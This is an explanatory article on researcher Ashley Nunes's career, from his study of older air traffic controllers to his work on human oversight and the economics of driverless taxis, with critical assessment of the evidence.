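# Ashley Nunes: career and research, from air traffic control to driverless taxis

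## Training in human factors and the study of older air traffic controllers, to 2009

Ashley Nunes studies how safely people operate transport, how governments regulate it and what it costs. He earned a doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign with a study of ageing air traffic controllers, worked for an aviation contractor in Washington, and then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he turned to automated driving. In later posts at Harvard Law School and at policy institutes, he moved toward economics, studying first the cost of driverless taxis and then electric vehicles. He also writes for the general press. *Ashley Nunes*, a biography published by the debate organisation Intelligence Squared US, lists the Financial Times, the Washington Post and the Atlantic among his outlets.

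### Human factors and the controller's job

Human factors is the study of how people perform when they work with machines and how to design machines and jobs to suit people. It draws on engineering psychology, a branch of psychology that runs experiments on attention, memory and decision-making. An engineering psychologist might measure how many moving objects a person can track at once. A human factors specialist would use that number to decide how many aircraft one controller should handle and what the display should show.

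Air traffic control suits this kind of research because the work is almost entirely mental. A controller watches a block of airspace on a display and tells pilots by radio to turn, climb, descend or change speed, so that no two aircraft come too close. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are heading for a point where their paths cross. One is 60 nautical miles away and flying at 480 knots; the other is 50 miles away at 375 knots. The farther one gets there first, after seven and a half minutes, when the other is only about three miles away. Controllers of high-altitude traffic normally have to keep five miles between aircraft, so the controller needs to give an instruction now. If one of the aircraft is also climbing, the controller has to predict its altitude as well, and there may be a dozen others on the screen.

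Software can do that calculation. The controller then supervises the software instead of making the prediction, which means watching it, deciding whether to believe an alert, and stepping in when something looks wrong. Nunes later told Airport Technology, a trade publication, that controllers no longer need to be as good at predicting collisions because alarms and alerts help them, and that this reduces their stress. But people who seldom make a judgement by hand lose practice at it, and they will need that skill when the software fails. Nunes later applied the same concern to driverless cars.

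Expectations of automation were already high when Nunes entered the field. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) described steady progress in failure detection, weather prediction and the planning of many flight paths at once, and foresaw revolutionary changes in the aids that controllers use. A year later, the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) proposed a rule for choosing such aids, called "human-centered automation", which was to automate the tasks people are weak at and leave them the ones they are strong at. To apply the rule, a designer has to know what controllers are weak at and whether this changes with age.

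### The dissertation and the experiment with Arthur Kramer

Nunes began studying the effects of age under Arthur Kramer, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. In *Still Competent after All These Years* (2009), the university ranked Kramer among the leading US experts on how mental abilities decline with age. Kramer chaired the doctoral committee for Nunes's dissertation, *Assessing the Degree to Which Domain Specific Experience Can Offset Age-Related Decline* (2006). The university lists the dissertation under psychology, while later biographies, including the one from Intelligence Squared US, give the field as engineering psychology, a branch of psychology.

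Psychologists who study ageing distinguish fluid intelligence, which covers memory capacity and speed of recall, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill that people build up through years of attention and practice. Fluid intelligence declines through adult life, while crystallized intelligence is preserved much better. Air traffic control draws heavily on both, and theory alone does not establish whether an older controller's loss of fluid intelligence or gain in crystallized intelligence matters more on the job.

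In the dissertation's abstract, Nunes reported that experience reduced the effect of age on the basic abilities that underlie the work, but that this protection was "highly limited in scope". The protection was more evident on complex tasks. This is slightly surprising, because one might expect age to do the most damage where the work is hardest. A likely explanation is that controllers can use what they know when handling a screen full of traffic, but not in a simple laboratory test.

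Nunes and Kramer published the full account in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied* in March 2009, as *Experience-Based Mitigation of Age-Related Performance Declines*. The paper almost certainly grew out of the dissertation, since its question and design are so similar. They recruited 36 licensed controllers and 36 people who had never done the job. Half of each group was older and half younger. The older controllers averaged 57 years of age and 34 years of experience, and the younger ones 24 and just under two. All the controllers were Canadian because Canada let controllers work until 65, past the age at which American controllers had to stop.

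Nunes and Kramer tested young and old non-controllers as well as young and old controllers. The gap between the young and old non-controllers shows what age does without experience. If the gap between young and old controllers is smaller, experience (or something that goes with it) is making up for part of the loss with age. If the study had included only controllers, a small gap might simply have meant that the tests were easy.

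All participants took cognitive tests. According to AVweb's *Study Shows Older Controllers Can Do The Job*, the tests measured processing speed, working memory (holding information in mind while using it), visual and spatial processing, task switching, and inhibitory control (holding back a wrong response). Participants then did four simulated air traffic control tasks of varying difficulty.

The older people did worse on most of the cognitive tests, whether or not they were controllers. On the simple tasks, the older controllers, aged 53 to 64, performed much like other people their age, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Older air traffic controllers perform as well as young on job-related tasks*. Kramer said they were "not superpeople in a cognitive sense". In the simulations, however, the older controllers performed about as well as the young controllers, while the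 older non-controllers had significant deficits. Experience helped most on the most complex problems.

Older controllers also issued fewer commands than younger ones and got the same results. Nunes and Kramer described them as working in a "more measured fashion". This may be the study's most useful detail, because it suggests how the compensation works. Every command takes radio time and adds something to remember and check. A controller who sees that one early turn can replace three later ones needs less speed and memory to keep the same traffic apart. The experiment did not test that explanation directly, though, and general caution could also produce the lower count.

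### Whether controllers should work past 56

Nunes and Kramer concluded that employers should judge workers by ability, not age, and that the United States should reconsider its 1972 rule that controllers retire at 56. In *Review of the Scientific Basis for the Mandatory Separation*, Broach and Schroeder (2005) examined the congressional testimony behind the rule and found no data pointing to that particular age. The argument for 56 seems to have been that burnout was likely in the mid-fifties, that a person hired before 31 would by then have 25 years of service, and that there would still be time for another career. Broach and Schroeder worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs most US controllers. They concluded that research since 1971 gave no "firm foundation" for either keeping or dropping the rule. They noted that mental abilities in general decline by less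 than 1 percent a year, with no sudden drop in the fifties.

The rule had weak support even before Nunes and Kramer tested anyone, but their experiment may not be strong enough to justify replacing it. The best reason for doubt is an earlier FAA study with a much larger sample. Heil's *An Investigation of the Relationship Between Chronological Age and Indicators of Job Performance* (1999) used data on 828 controllers at 12 centres that handle traffic between airports. The controllers took a two-hour computer test in which they watched realistic traffic scenarios and had 25 seconds to answer each question. Two peers and two supervisors also rated each controller on a seven-point scale.

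| Age of controllers | Mean score on the computer test | Mean rating by peers and supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 31 or younger | 189.1 | 4.98 |
| 32–37 | 192.5 | 5.10 |
| 38–43 | 193.4 | 5.22 |
| 44–49 | 190.5 | 5.44 |
| 50 or older | 178.5 | 4.75 |

Performance rose with age, levelled off, and then fell, and on the computer test the oldest group scored below even the youngest. The conflict with Nunes and Kramer is weaker than these results suggest. Only 30 of Heil's controllers were 50 or older, and age explained just 4 percent of the variation in test scores and 2 percent of the variation in ratings. Many controllers over 45 outscored younger colleagues. The short time limit may also have penalized people who were slower but no less accurate. Heil noted that weak older controllers may not have volunteered, which would hide some of the decline, and that the best ones may already have gone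 into management, which would exaggerate it.

Heil's data also reveal two weaknesses in the later experiment. First, it was small. Heil's oldest and youngest groups differed on the computer test by about three quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. A single comparison of 18 people with 18 others would miss a gap of that size roughly four times in ten. Nunes and Kramer used several tasks, which helps, but failing to find a difference is still much weaker than showing that the two groups are equally capable. Second, the younger controllers were near-beginners, aged 24 with less than two years on the job, while Heil's results put peak performance somewhere between 35 and 45. A controller of 57 could match a beginner and still be well below his or her own best. That may be safe enough, since the system already lets beginners separate traffic, but it is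 a more modest finding than the headlines suggested.

People who cope badly with the work tend to leave it, so anyone still controlling traffic at 57 has been through a long selection. The older controllers' ordinary scores on the cognitive tests count against the idea that they were an elite in raw ability, though they could still have been an elite at controlling traffic. Selection also happens at entry. In *How Life Experience Shapes Cognitive Control Strategies*, Arbula, Capizzi and colleagues (2016) tested trainee controllers and university students over time and found that the trainees were better at juggling tasks and ignoring distractions before their training began. Some of the difference between controllers and non-controllers is therefore probably not due to experience. Properly separating the effects of selection and experience would require following the same people for decades,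 which nobody had done when Broach and Schroeder reviewed the field.

In *Dangerous Data* (2009), on the blog Get the Flick, a controller objected that the study's tasks were simulated and that the job consists of the memory and quick decisions on which older people did worse. The first point is fair. The second assumes that slower performance on a laboratory test means worse control of traffic, which the experiment put in doubt. Real-world records have not settled the question. Broach had earlier compared age with the recorded errors of 3,724 controllers and found a curved relationship, but Broach and Schroeder acknowledged that the result was not definitive without figures for the hours each person had spent working traffic.

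A newer study casts doubt on the simulation result. Switzerland wanted to raise its own retirement age for controllers, and Baumgartner, Cabon and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Evaluation of the Impact of an Increase in the Retirement Age*, tested 64 controllers aged 28 to 59. On the cognitive tests, the older controllers were slower on several abilities but just as accurate. In the traffic simulation they were slower and performed worse, the reverse of what Nunes and Kramer had found. The simulators may explain the difference, since experience can help only if the task is similar enough to the real work for old habits to apply. Baumgartner and colleagues urged caution about the Canadian result because it compared different people of different ages. They nonetheless proposed cognitive screening and peer review for controllers who wish to stay on, which is close to what Nunes and Kramer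 wanted. The first nine volunteers had taken the screening test when the study came out.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), had a different complaint. Its spokesman, Doug Church, told AVweb that the report "reached the right conclusion but offered the wrong recommendation". Church agreed that veteran controllers were highly skilled, but said they were burned out and that only 2 percent of those who had retired in the previous three years had stayed until 56. He added that Canadian workloads were very different. FAA research does not support the belief that the job is unusually stressful, so the burnout explanation is open to question. The 2 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because a higher age limit would not retain people who leave before they reach the present one. Controllers can take a full pension at 50 after 20 years of service, or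 at any age after 25, as FLYING noted in *Trump Administration Considering ATC Retirement Age Change*.

The same argument came back in 2025, when Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to use an existing power to exempt controllers from the rule until they turn 61, as FLYING reported in *Duffy Will Allow Air Traffic Controllers to Work Past 56*. The country was then short of about 3,000 controllers. NATCA (2025) replied that only 49 would reach 56 in the following 12 months, and that 18 of them worked at facilities where the FAA already regularly approved such requests. Even if all 49 stayed, they would fill less than 2 percent of the gap. The experiment reasonably supports exempting individuals who can show that they still do the job well. It only weakly supports raising the age limit for everyone, and neither change would do much about the shortage.

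Nunes moved from Illinois to CSSI Inc. in Washington. According to a CSSI job advertisement, *SME*, the company has worked since 1990 on transport safety and the efficiency of US airspace for government and commercial clients. The public record gives no firm dates for his time there. One later biography mentions work for the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department. The Intelligence Squared US biography omits both posts and goes from his doctorate to his writing.

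## MIT and the turn to automated driving, with Bryan Reimer and Joseph Coughlin

Nunes next worked at MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics (CTL). No public source seems to give the dates of his appointment. The best record is undated notes by MIT News, the institute's news office, on its researchers' press articles. MIT News called Nunes a research scientist at the centre when he wrote in the Atlantic about a proposal to privatize American air traffic control, and again when he wrote in the Washington Post about President Trump's version of the plan. Fortune (2017) reported that Trump was seeking that change in June 2017, so Nunes was probably at MIT by about then. The first firm date is 15 April 2018, when The Independent published *Driverless cars are not ready for the road*, which Nunes signed as an MIT research scientist. The publication date comes from TransportXtra's *Accidents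 lead to negative coverage of driverless cars* (2018).

In other notes the office called him a research affiliate, a title that universities usually give to people who work with them without being on the regular staff. MIT News once attached him to the Department of Urban Studies and Planning. The two titles do not follow a clear order. When the press covered his research on the cost of driverless taxis, MIT News called him an affiliate in connection with The Economist and a research scientist in connection with the Financial Times. The podcast Autonocast introduced him as a Harvard researcher when it discussed the same work in *Ashley Nunes on Robotaxi Economics*. He may well have kept a tie to MIT after his main work moved elsewhere.

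### The AgeLab, Reimer and Coughlin

MIT News also placed Nunes at the AgeLab, a research group within CTL that studies how people live as they grow older. Driving is part of that subject because older people who can no longer drive may lose the means to shop, see a doctor or visit friends. The lab's founder, Joseph Coughlin, works on ageing more broadly. MIT AgeLab's *Transportation & Livable Communities* lists a 2025 paper in which he and four colleagues examined the language people use about retirement.

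Bryan Reimer, an industrial engineer by training, studies what drivers pay attention to and how they use systems that do part of the driving. According to MIT AgeLab's *Bryan Reimer*, he combines laboratory experiments and driving simulators with field tests and "naturalistic" studies, in which researchers record people on their ordinary trips. Naturalistic studies matter because people behave well in a simulator when they know somebody is watching. A driver who has used a lane-keeping system for six months may also treat it differently from one who first used it that morning. Reimer founded the Advanced Vehicle Technology consortium, a partnership between MIT and industry, to study how drivers use such systems in cars already on sale.

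Reimer's group has continued to study these questions. Its 2025 papers cover how drivers adapt over time to the safeguards in partly automated cars, how they respond when the system hands back control, and how drivers and pedestrians around Boston use gestures to settle who goes first. In 2024 he joined two federal advisory bodies, one for the Department of Transportation and one on human factors in aviation safety, according to MIT CTL's *Bryan Reimer, PhD*. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society gave him its A. R. Lauer Safety Award in October 2025, according to MIT CTL (2025). He also published a book that year, *How to Make AI Useful*, with the futurist Magnus Lindkvist.

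### From control towers to cars

Neither Nunes nor MIT seems to have explained publicly why he took up automated driving. Judging by his publications, he was still writing mostly about aviation when he came to MIT. Scientific American's list of his articles has three on air travel before one on fuel economy rules for cars, and MIT News noted an article in which he questioned the rule that pilots need 1,500 hours of flying experience.

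Nunes's Scientific American article *Air Traffic Control without Towers* is very close to his later work on cars. It described "remote towers", in which controllers sit in a windowless room miles from the airport and watch pictures sent by cameras and sensors. Sweden opened the first one in April 2015, for an airport 123 kilometres from the controllers. A remote tower saves the cost of a building, but Nunes thought the main benefit would come from letting one facility manage several airports, because controllers' salaries in the United States alone came to $2.8 billion a year.

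Nadine Sarter, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Nunes that a controller who switches between airports might lose track of which one is on the screen, or might know which one it is and still apply the other's procedures. Nunes considered sharing controllers between airports workable, but wrote that there was little data on how it would affect safety.

The arrangement in the article is nearly the one that robotaxi companies later adopted, although the article is not about cars. A robotaxi is a driverless vehicle that carries paying passengers as part of a company's fleet. In both cases someone far away watches through cameras, and the company saves money if that person can look after more than one site or vehicle. The errors that Sarter described could also occur with robotaxis. A remote worker who has just dealt with a taxi in Phoenix might misjudge a junction in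 San Francisco, where the rules or road layout differ.

Nunes drew a general lesson from aviation in a Financial Times article on the Ethiopian Airlines crash. "The more automated the system, the more crucial the human operator becomes," he wrote, in a passage quoted by MIT News. He reasoned that automation changes the kind of labour a job needs but does not remove it. This is an old idea in human factors, and Nunes was not alone in applying it to cars. Gottlieb (2018), in *When Robots Take the Wheel*, reported that Najmedin Meshkati, who had taught aviation safety at the University of Southern California for 25 years, was one of many experts who saw the automated cockpit as a cautionary tale for driverless cars.

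### The 2018 comment in Nature and its critics

In a comment in the journal Nature titled "People must retain control of autonomous vehicles", Nunes, Reimer and Coughlin argued that legislation did not sufficiently account for the risks of automated vehicles, whose software does some or all of the driving. According to MIT News, they wanted policymakers to work more closely with academics and manufacturers on the rules, but expected this to be very hard because the research crosses so many disciplines.

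Few people would object to better consultation, but the title makes a more contentious claim, which safety engineers on the SystemSafety mailing list soon discussed. In *Nature article on driverless cars*, Peter Ladkin (2018) agreed with much of the comment but thought it presented its arguments too weakly. Another member had approvingly quoted a line saying that nobody can know exactly how an automated car will behave in every situation. Ladkin replied that the same is true of most software systems, including those that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency, and that engineers can have high confidence in those. He asked what makes cars different.

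Nunes had offered an answer in The Independent the day before. The software in automated cars relies on deep learning, so it learns from many example traffic scenes instead of following rules written by engineers. If a car encounters something unlike those examples, Nunes wrote, its reaction is "anyone's guess". A reactor's shutdown system, by contrast, has a narrow job and responds to a short list of conditions.

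But the answer weakens the parallel with aviation. In a later message Ladkin called the comparison "apples with oranges", because cars depend on deep learning and commercial aircraft makers avoid it. Pilots supervise software whose behaviour engineers can largely specify beforehand, so a good record of human supervision in the air does not show that it will work on the road. The lessons about people probably still hold, since boredom affects supervisors the same way whatever software is running.

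Ladkin's main complaint was that the authors recommended human supervision without addressing its "known and unsolved issues". He did not list them, but they probably include the loss of practice that also affects controllers who supervise software. People's attention also drifts when they watch a machine that nearly always works, and they may then have only seconds to understand an unfamiliar emergency and act. A supporter of full automation could therefore argue that keeping a person in control makes the car more dangerous than leaving the software alone. Ladkin did not endorse that argument, but he thought the authors had left themselves open to it.

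One of the deaths that Nunes discussed in The Independent was that of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California while running on its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The system required Huang to keep his hands on the wheel, but they were not on it in the seconds before the crash. Nunes cited the death as evidence that the technology still needs oversight, but it is at least as good evidence that oversight by a person in the driving seat can fail. Reimer knew this problem well from years of measuring drivers' attention, so the omission that Ladkin complained of is rather surprising.

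Bishop (2018), chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, suggested in the same discussion that the authors should perhaps have reversed their conclusion, so that the driver would always drive and the automation would only warn, or brake if the driver ignored the warning. This keeps the driver alert and in practice, and leaves the monitoring to a machine, which doesn't tire. Bishop would have started with the accidents that automation could most easily prevent, such as drivers hitting stopped vehicles while looking at their phones. His proposal fits the evidence on human attention better than having drivers supervise the automation, but it gives up most of what people want from a driverless car, including transport for those who cannot drive.

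Nunes also wrote in The Independent that Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, had covered more than 350,000 miles in California in the previous year, and that people had intervened 63 times, or roughly once every 5,600 miles. Nunes doubted that the cars would have stayed safe without human intervention. That may be right, but not every intervention necessarily prevented a crash, and the figure does not measure how often an ordinary driver would have made a mistake over the same distance. Nunes wrote that removing people requires "a guarantee of technological perfection". That standard is too high, because human drivers do not meet it either. A more useful test is whether the car is safer without a supervisor than with one, which cannot be determined from the number of interventions.

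### Remote operators and the people behind driverless cars

In remote oversight, people elsewhere supervise driverless vehicles and can advise them or intervene. In an article for Wired, Nunes called for legislation to regulate the "teleoperators" who assist robotaxis in emergencies that need human judgement. MIT News quoted his view that the benefits of self-driving technology will require "that safety and profitability go hand-in-hand". Remote oversight can easily bring these goals into conflict, because a company saves money by assigning each worker more cars, which leaves the worker less attention for each.

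From this Nunes developed the claim he has repeated most often, that driverless does not mean "humanless". According to MIT News, he applied it to Waymo's support and safety staff in the Financial Times and to pilotless aircraft for the BBC. He also meant people who do work other than driving. *The true flaw of driverless cars isn't the tech*, an article reproduced by R Street, introduces his remark by pointing out that a taxi driver also keeps the car fuelled and discourages passengers from misbehaving. Somebody still has to do those jobs when there is no driver. His next studies examined what all this labour costs.

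The companies' own accounts support the basic claim. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put human "safety monitors" in the passenger seats, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025). Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had launched its robotaxis with remote operators who could take control if necessary. American companies mostly describe a more limited role for remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey in 2026, gives seven companies' answers to questions about these workers. They generally do not steer, brake or accelerate. When a car cannot proceed, or its software cannot determine how to, they respond to its request for guidance or approve a plan, and the software keeps driving. Tesla was an exception, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10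 miles per hour.

The distinction between steering a car remotely and advising it matters for safety because pictures and instructions take time to travel. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. A car moving at 30 miles per hour covers 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, and about another 11 before the reply arrives. If someone is steering remotely, that delay could cause the car to hit a pedestrian. It matters much less if someone is telling a stationary car which side of a roadworks cone to pass. Markey's office, which is sharply critical of the industry, cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that no research has set a limit for remote advice.

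All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The machine now checks the person, which reverses the relationship in the title of the Nature comment. This check does not always work. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The case counts against trusting the software to catch every human error, and against assuming that adding a person necessarily makes a car safer.

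Nunes's stronger prediction has fared worse. In USA Today he called it "an unlikely prospect at best" that society would hand control of public safety to algorithms before they were proven faultless, according to MIT News. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, reports that the leading robotaxi company now provides more than 400,000 trips a week. According to Funk and O'Neil's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), federal regulators have also begun to approve robotaxis without steering wheels and may eventually allow them to omit brake pedals. A passenger in such a car could not take over even in an emergency. People still help run the service, but they no longer have the kind of control Nunes thought the public would insist on.

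His call for rules on remote operators, however, seems more justified now than when he made it. Markey's office found no federal standards for the work. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) explains that the federal government traditionally oversees vehicle safety while states license drivers. Remote work does not fit well under either, since most remote workers do not drive the cars. Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, and the company requires them to hold a local driving licence, not an American one. In 2018 Nunes could cite a count of how often people had stepped in during Waymo's tests, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff help the cars, so outsiders cannot tell how often driverless trips still depend on them.

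## Studies of what driverless taxis cost and whom they would help, 2019 to 2020

In 2019 Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, a colleague at MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics, studied whether a robotaxi in San Francisco could match the cost per mile of owning a car. They included the cost of the labour that driverless taxis still need.

Carmakers were counting on something close to that. General Motors estimated that ride-hailing cost about $3 a mile, most of it for the driver, and expected a driverless ride to cost about $1 a mile, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). The theory was that everyone would travel by robotaxi at that price. Robotaxis would have looked better if Nunes and Hernandez had compared them with ride-hailing instead, but ride-hailing then made up only 1 percent of the miles people travelled. To grow much beyond that share, a robotaxi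 company would have to win over car owners.

### The San Francisco model

Nunes and Hernandez explained their method in *The Cost of Self-Driving Cars Will Be the Biggest Barrier* (Harvard Business Review, 2019). They calculated what it costs to own an older car in the Bay Area. Then they used public financial data on the local taxi industry to estimate what a robotaxi company would spend on vehicles, licences, insurance, maintenance, cleaning, fuel and safety oversight, and added the profit that investors would expect. They estimated that a robotaxi would cost nearly three times as much per mile as an older car.

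Earlier forecasts had been far more optimistic. Niedermeyer (2019), in *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis*, traced much of the optimism to Lawrence Burns and others at Columbia University, who had imagined a shared fleet of very light electric vehicles and estimated a cost of $2 a day. Nunes and Hernandez instead estimated the cost of using driverless cars in the taxi business as it already existed. This makes their figures easier to check, but the figures also include any inefficiencies of that business.

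In the full working paper, owning a car cost 72 cents a mile and riding in a robotaxi cost $1.58 to $6.01 a mile. The authors allowed $15,000 for the vehicle, which they admitted was unrealistically low. They also allowed $250,000 for a medallion (the licence to run a taxi), $9,600 a year for insurance and $211,662 a year for remote oversight. They set capacity utilization, the share of a taxi's available service that paying passengers use, at 52 percent, the same as the existing fleet's.

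The oversight figure matters most. It comes to about $24 for every hour of the year, so it probably represents one desk staffed day and night. If so, the fare depends heavily on how many taxis share the desk. If each taxi drives 80,000 miles a year and carries passengers for 52 percent of them, or 41,600 miles, a taxi with its own desk would have to charge $5.09 per passenger mile for oversight alone. If ten taxis shared the desk, each would have to charge 51 cents. That saving of $4.58 is close to the $4.43 between the two ends of the paper's range, which suggests that fleet size explains most of the range. Higher utilization would also lower the charge, to 26 cents if the ten taxis never ran empty.

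Niedermeyer reported that in the model the savings from a larger fleet ran out at about ten taxis. He also expected supporters of robotaxis to object that the model included the cost of a medallion, which traditional taxis need. That objection would have been correct, because the San Francisco County Transportation Authority states that the city has no permitting role for driverless passenger services, so a robotaxi company does not need to buy a medallion. But the mistake does not change the result. In the ten-taxi example, oversight costs 51 cents a mile, and the authors allowed another 27 cents for profit. Together these come to 78 cents, which is more than the full cost of owning a car, even without the costs of buying, insuring and cleaning the taxis.

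Nunes and Hernandez acknowledged that they had studied only one city, The Irish Times noted. Headlines had made their model seem more broadly based than it was.

### What it would take to match car ownership

The journal version, *Autonomous taxis & public health* (Nunes and Hernandez, 2020), gave the conditions under which a robotaxi would be as cheap as a private car. If each taxi carried one rider at a time, utilization would have to rise from 52 to 100 percent and profit fall from 27 to 17 cents a mile. The same result can be calculated from the working paper's lowest fare. A taxi charging $1.58 a mile at 52 percent utilization could charge 82 cents if it were never empty, and 72 cents if it also made 10 cents less profit. Some press coverage wrongly presented the cut in profit as enough by itself.

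No taxi can reach 100 percent, because it has to drive empty between passengers. The first condition therefore implies that robotaxis carrying one rider at a time cannot match the cost of owning a car.

The remaining option is for passengers to share rides. Nunes and Hernandez calculated that average occupancy would have to rise from 1.67 people to 2.2, or to 2.92 if the company cut fares further to tempt people out of their own cars. Split among 2.2 riders, $1.58 comes to 72 cents each. Among 2.92 it comes to 54 cents, a quarter less than the cost of ownership. Nunes told Transport Energy Strategies, a consultancy's podcast, that it is hard to persuade people to share because passengers are going to different places and every extra stop makes the trip longer.

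These conditions seem to favor robotaxis too much in one respect, because they compare one rider's share of a taxi fare with the whole cost of a car. A couple driving together pay 72 cents a mile between them, but in a taxi they would pay $1.58. Sharing a taxi at 2.2 riders costs the same as owning a car only for people who would otherwise drive alone.

In another respect, the comparison may be too harsh on robotaxis. Much of the cost of a private car, such as the purchase price and insurance, doesn't depend on mileage, so a household that drives little pays much more per mile than average. A robotaxi could become cheaper for that household long before it did for a commuter. Robotaxis compare less well for anyone who intends to keep a car anyway, since one more trip in it costs only fuel and wear. They might therefore replace a family's seldom-used second car but not its first.

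The authors ended by considering the value of the driver's time, which the 72-cent figure leaves out. A taxi passenger can work or sleep instead of driving. At $1.58 a mile, the taxi costs 86 cents a mile more, or about $17 an hour at an average speed of 20 miles an hour. Anyone who values an hour free of driving at more than that would be better off taking the taxi. This is probably the strongest case for robotaxis that their figures allow, but it applies best to people with high pay.

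### Who would benefit

Nunes took up that problem in a column for Nature in May 2019, "Driverless cars: researchers have made a wrong turn". He complained that well-meaning academics were repeating the industry's talking points and neglecting the most important question: who stood to gain from the technology's power to save lives. He relied on work by Sam Harper, an epidemiologist at McGill University, according to the university's *Driverless cars*. Harper and his colleagues had found that American road deaths fell between 1995 and 2010, but that some socio-economic groups benefited more than others.

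Part of the reason is that poorer people tend to drive older cars, which do worse in crash tests and lack newer safety features. These drivers would therefore gain more than most from a car that avoids crashes, but they are also the least able to pay extra for it. MIT News quoted Nunes as asking "whose lives would we actually be saving?" if those who most need the technology cannot get it. In 2020 he, Harper and Hernandez made the same case in an editorial for public health specialists.

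The argument depends on the cost model. If robotaxis became cheaper than old cars, the people at most risk would have good reason to switch, and the argument would largely no longer apply. The argument also leaves out people outside the vehicle. A pedestrian in a poor district is safer whenever a robotaxi replaces a careless driver, whoever is riding in it. The effect could be large. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for the average human driver over 25 million miles, according to The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race*. But other people's robotaxis don't protect someone who runs an old car off the road alone at night, and single-vehicle crashes are one of the two kinds that Nunes and Hernandez blamed for almost all the deaths.

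Nunes returned to the subject in Nature Machine Intelligence with *Road safety, health inequity and the imminence of autonomous vehicles*, which examined three ways the industry hoped to make the technology affordable. Mass production lowers prices, as it did for mobile phones, but the article cited estimates that the self-driving hardware alone would still cost three times as much as the cars poor households use. Robotaxis spread the cost over many riders, but they still need human oversight and run empty for much of the day. Pooled rides cut the fare but take longer and arrive less predictably, a serious drawback for someone whose employer docks pay for lateness. The article also cited research linking long journeys with a lower chance of escaping poverty.

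The most original part of the argument is this last point, that the only change that would make driverless taxis financially viable is worst for the people it is meant to help.

Nunes and Hernandez's remedy was to subsidize riders. They pointed out, as Axios reported, that taxpayers already covered $18 billion of the $242 billion that road crashes cost the country each year. At 86 cents a mile, replacing a car that covers 10,000 miles a year would take a subsidy of $8,600 a year. Even if robotaxis ended every crash and freed the full $18 billion, that would be enough to replace only about two million cars.

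### The model against the robotaxis of 2025 and 2026

When Nunes and Hernandez estimated costs, they had no commercial robotaxi service to measure. Waymo opened its full-time service in San Francisco in August 2023, and California requires it to report its mileage. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, used those reports to analyse 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips up to December 2025. Waymo does not publish a cost per mile, so the cost figures below are outside estimates that The Economist gathered in late 2025.

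| | Nunes and Hernandez | Later evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity utilization | 52% | 54% of miles | Abdelhalim |
| People per ride | 1.67, with 2.2 needed | 1.4 | Abdelhalim |
| Price of a vehicle | $15,000 | $130,000–200,000 | The Economist |
| City medallion | $250,000 | No city permit | San Francisco County Transportation Authority |
| Robotaxi, per mile | $1.58–6.01 | $7–9 | The Economist |
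| Private car, per mile | $0.72 | About $1 | The Economist |

The utilization figure has held up well. It was the assumption easiest to challenge, because a company that controls its whole fleet should drive fewer miles without a passenger than independent taxi drivers do. *Economic and environmental benefits of automated electric vehicle ride-hailing services*, a modelling study of New York, calculated that automation could cut the city's 13,437 yellow cabs to 8,100, with each remaining cab doing about two thirds more work. Waymo's share of miles with a passenger rose from 36 percent in its first month, but has stayed between 55 and 57 percent since mid-2025.

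Harvard Business Review defined utilization by time, while Abdelhalim measured distance, which leaves out any hours a car spends parked. Utilization by time could therefore be lower than 54 percent.

Several causes of the empty miles look hard to remove. Abdelhalim told Streetsblog SF's *Why, Robot* (2026) that Waymo sends its cars out from depots, while Uber and Lyft drivers start from home, so they are already spread around the city. Charging also adds empty miles. According to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a Waymo Jaguar in continuous use can run down its battery in about six hours, and the San Francisco fleet has relied mainly on one depot in the south-east of its area.

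Uneven demand is another difficulty. Truslow and Higgins (2026), in *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits*, argued that a company with enough robotaxis for Friday night will have many of them idle on Tuesday morning, whereas human drivers can stay at home. Lyft, which has an interest in keeping human drivers on its platform, helped pay for their report, but the reasoning is sound. Nunes and Hernandez had complained that nobody in the field was discussing utilization. That was an exaggeration, since Niedermeyer had heard Ford executives call utilization the key to their plans and propose deliveries to fill the quiet hours.

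Passengers share rides less than the model required. Waymo's average of 1.4 passengers per trip has barely changed since the service began, and it is lower than the starting level that Nunes and Hernandez wanted to see increase.

The vehicle price was too low by a factor of about nine to thirteen. Nunes and Hernandez had chosen a low number on purpose, to show that robotaxis would struggle even if the cars were cheap, so the error strengthens their conclusion. However, it changes the explanation for why robotaxis would struggle. In 2019 they could say that capital cost was not the main obstacle, but it was clearly a large one for the robotaxis of 2025. A $150,000 car that lasts five years costs $30,000 a year, or 72 cents a mile over the 41,600 passenger miles in the earlier example, which is as much as they allowed for owning a car outright.

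Hardware is also the cost most likely to fall. The Economist reported that American-made lidars, the laser sensors on many of these cars, had dropped from $100,000 to little more than $1,000, and that Waymo was testing a cheaper Hyundai that needs fewer sensors. Tesla uses only cameras. Even so, the consultancy McKinsey expected that robotaxis would take a decade to fall below $2 a mile. That price is near the bottom of Nunes and Hernandez's range and still well above the cost of a private car.

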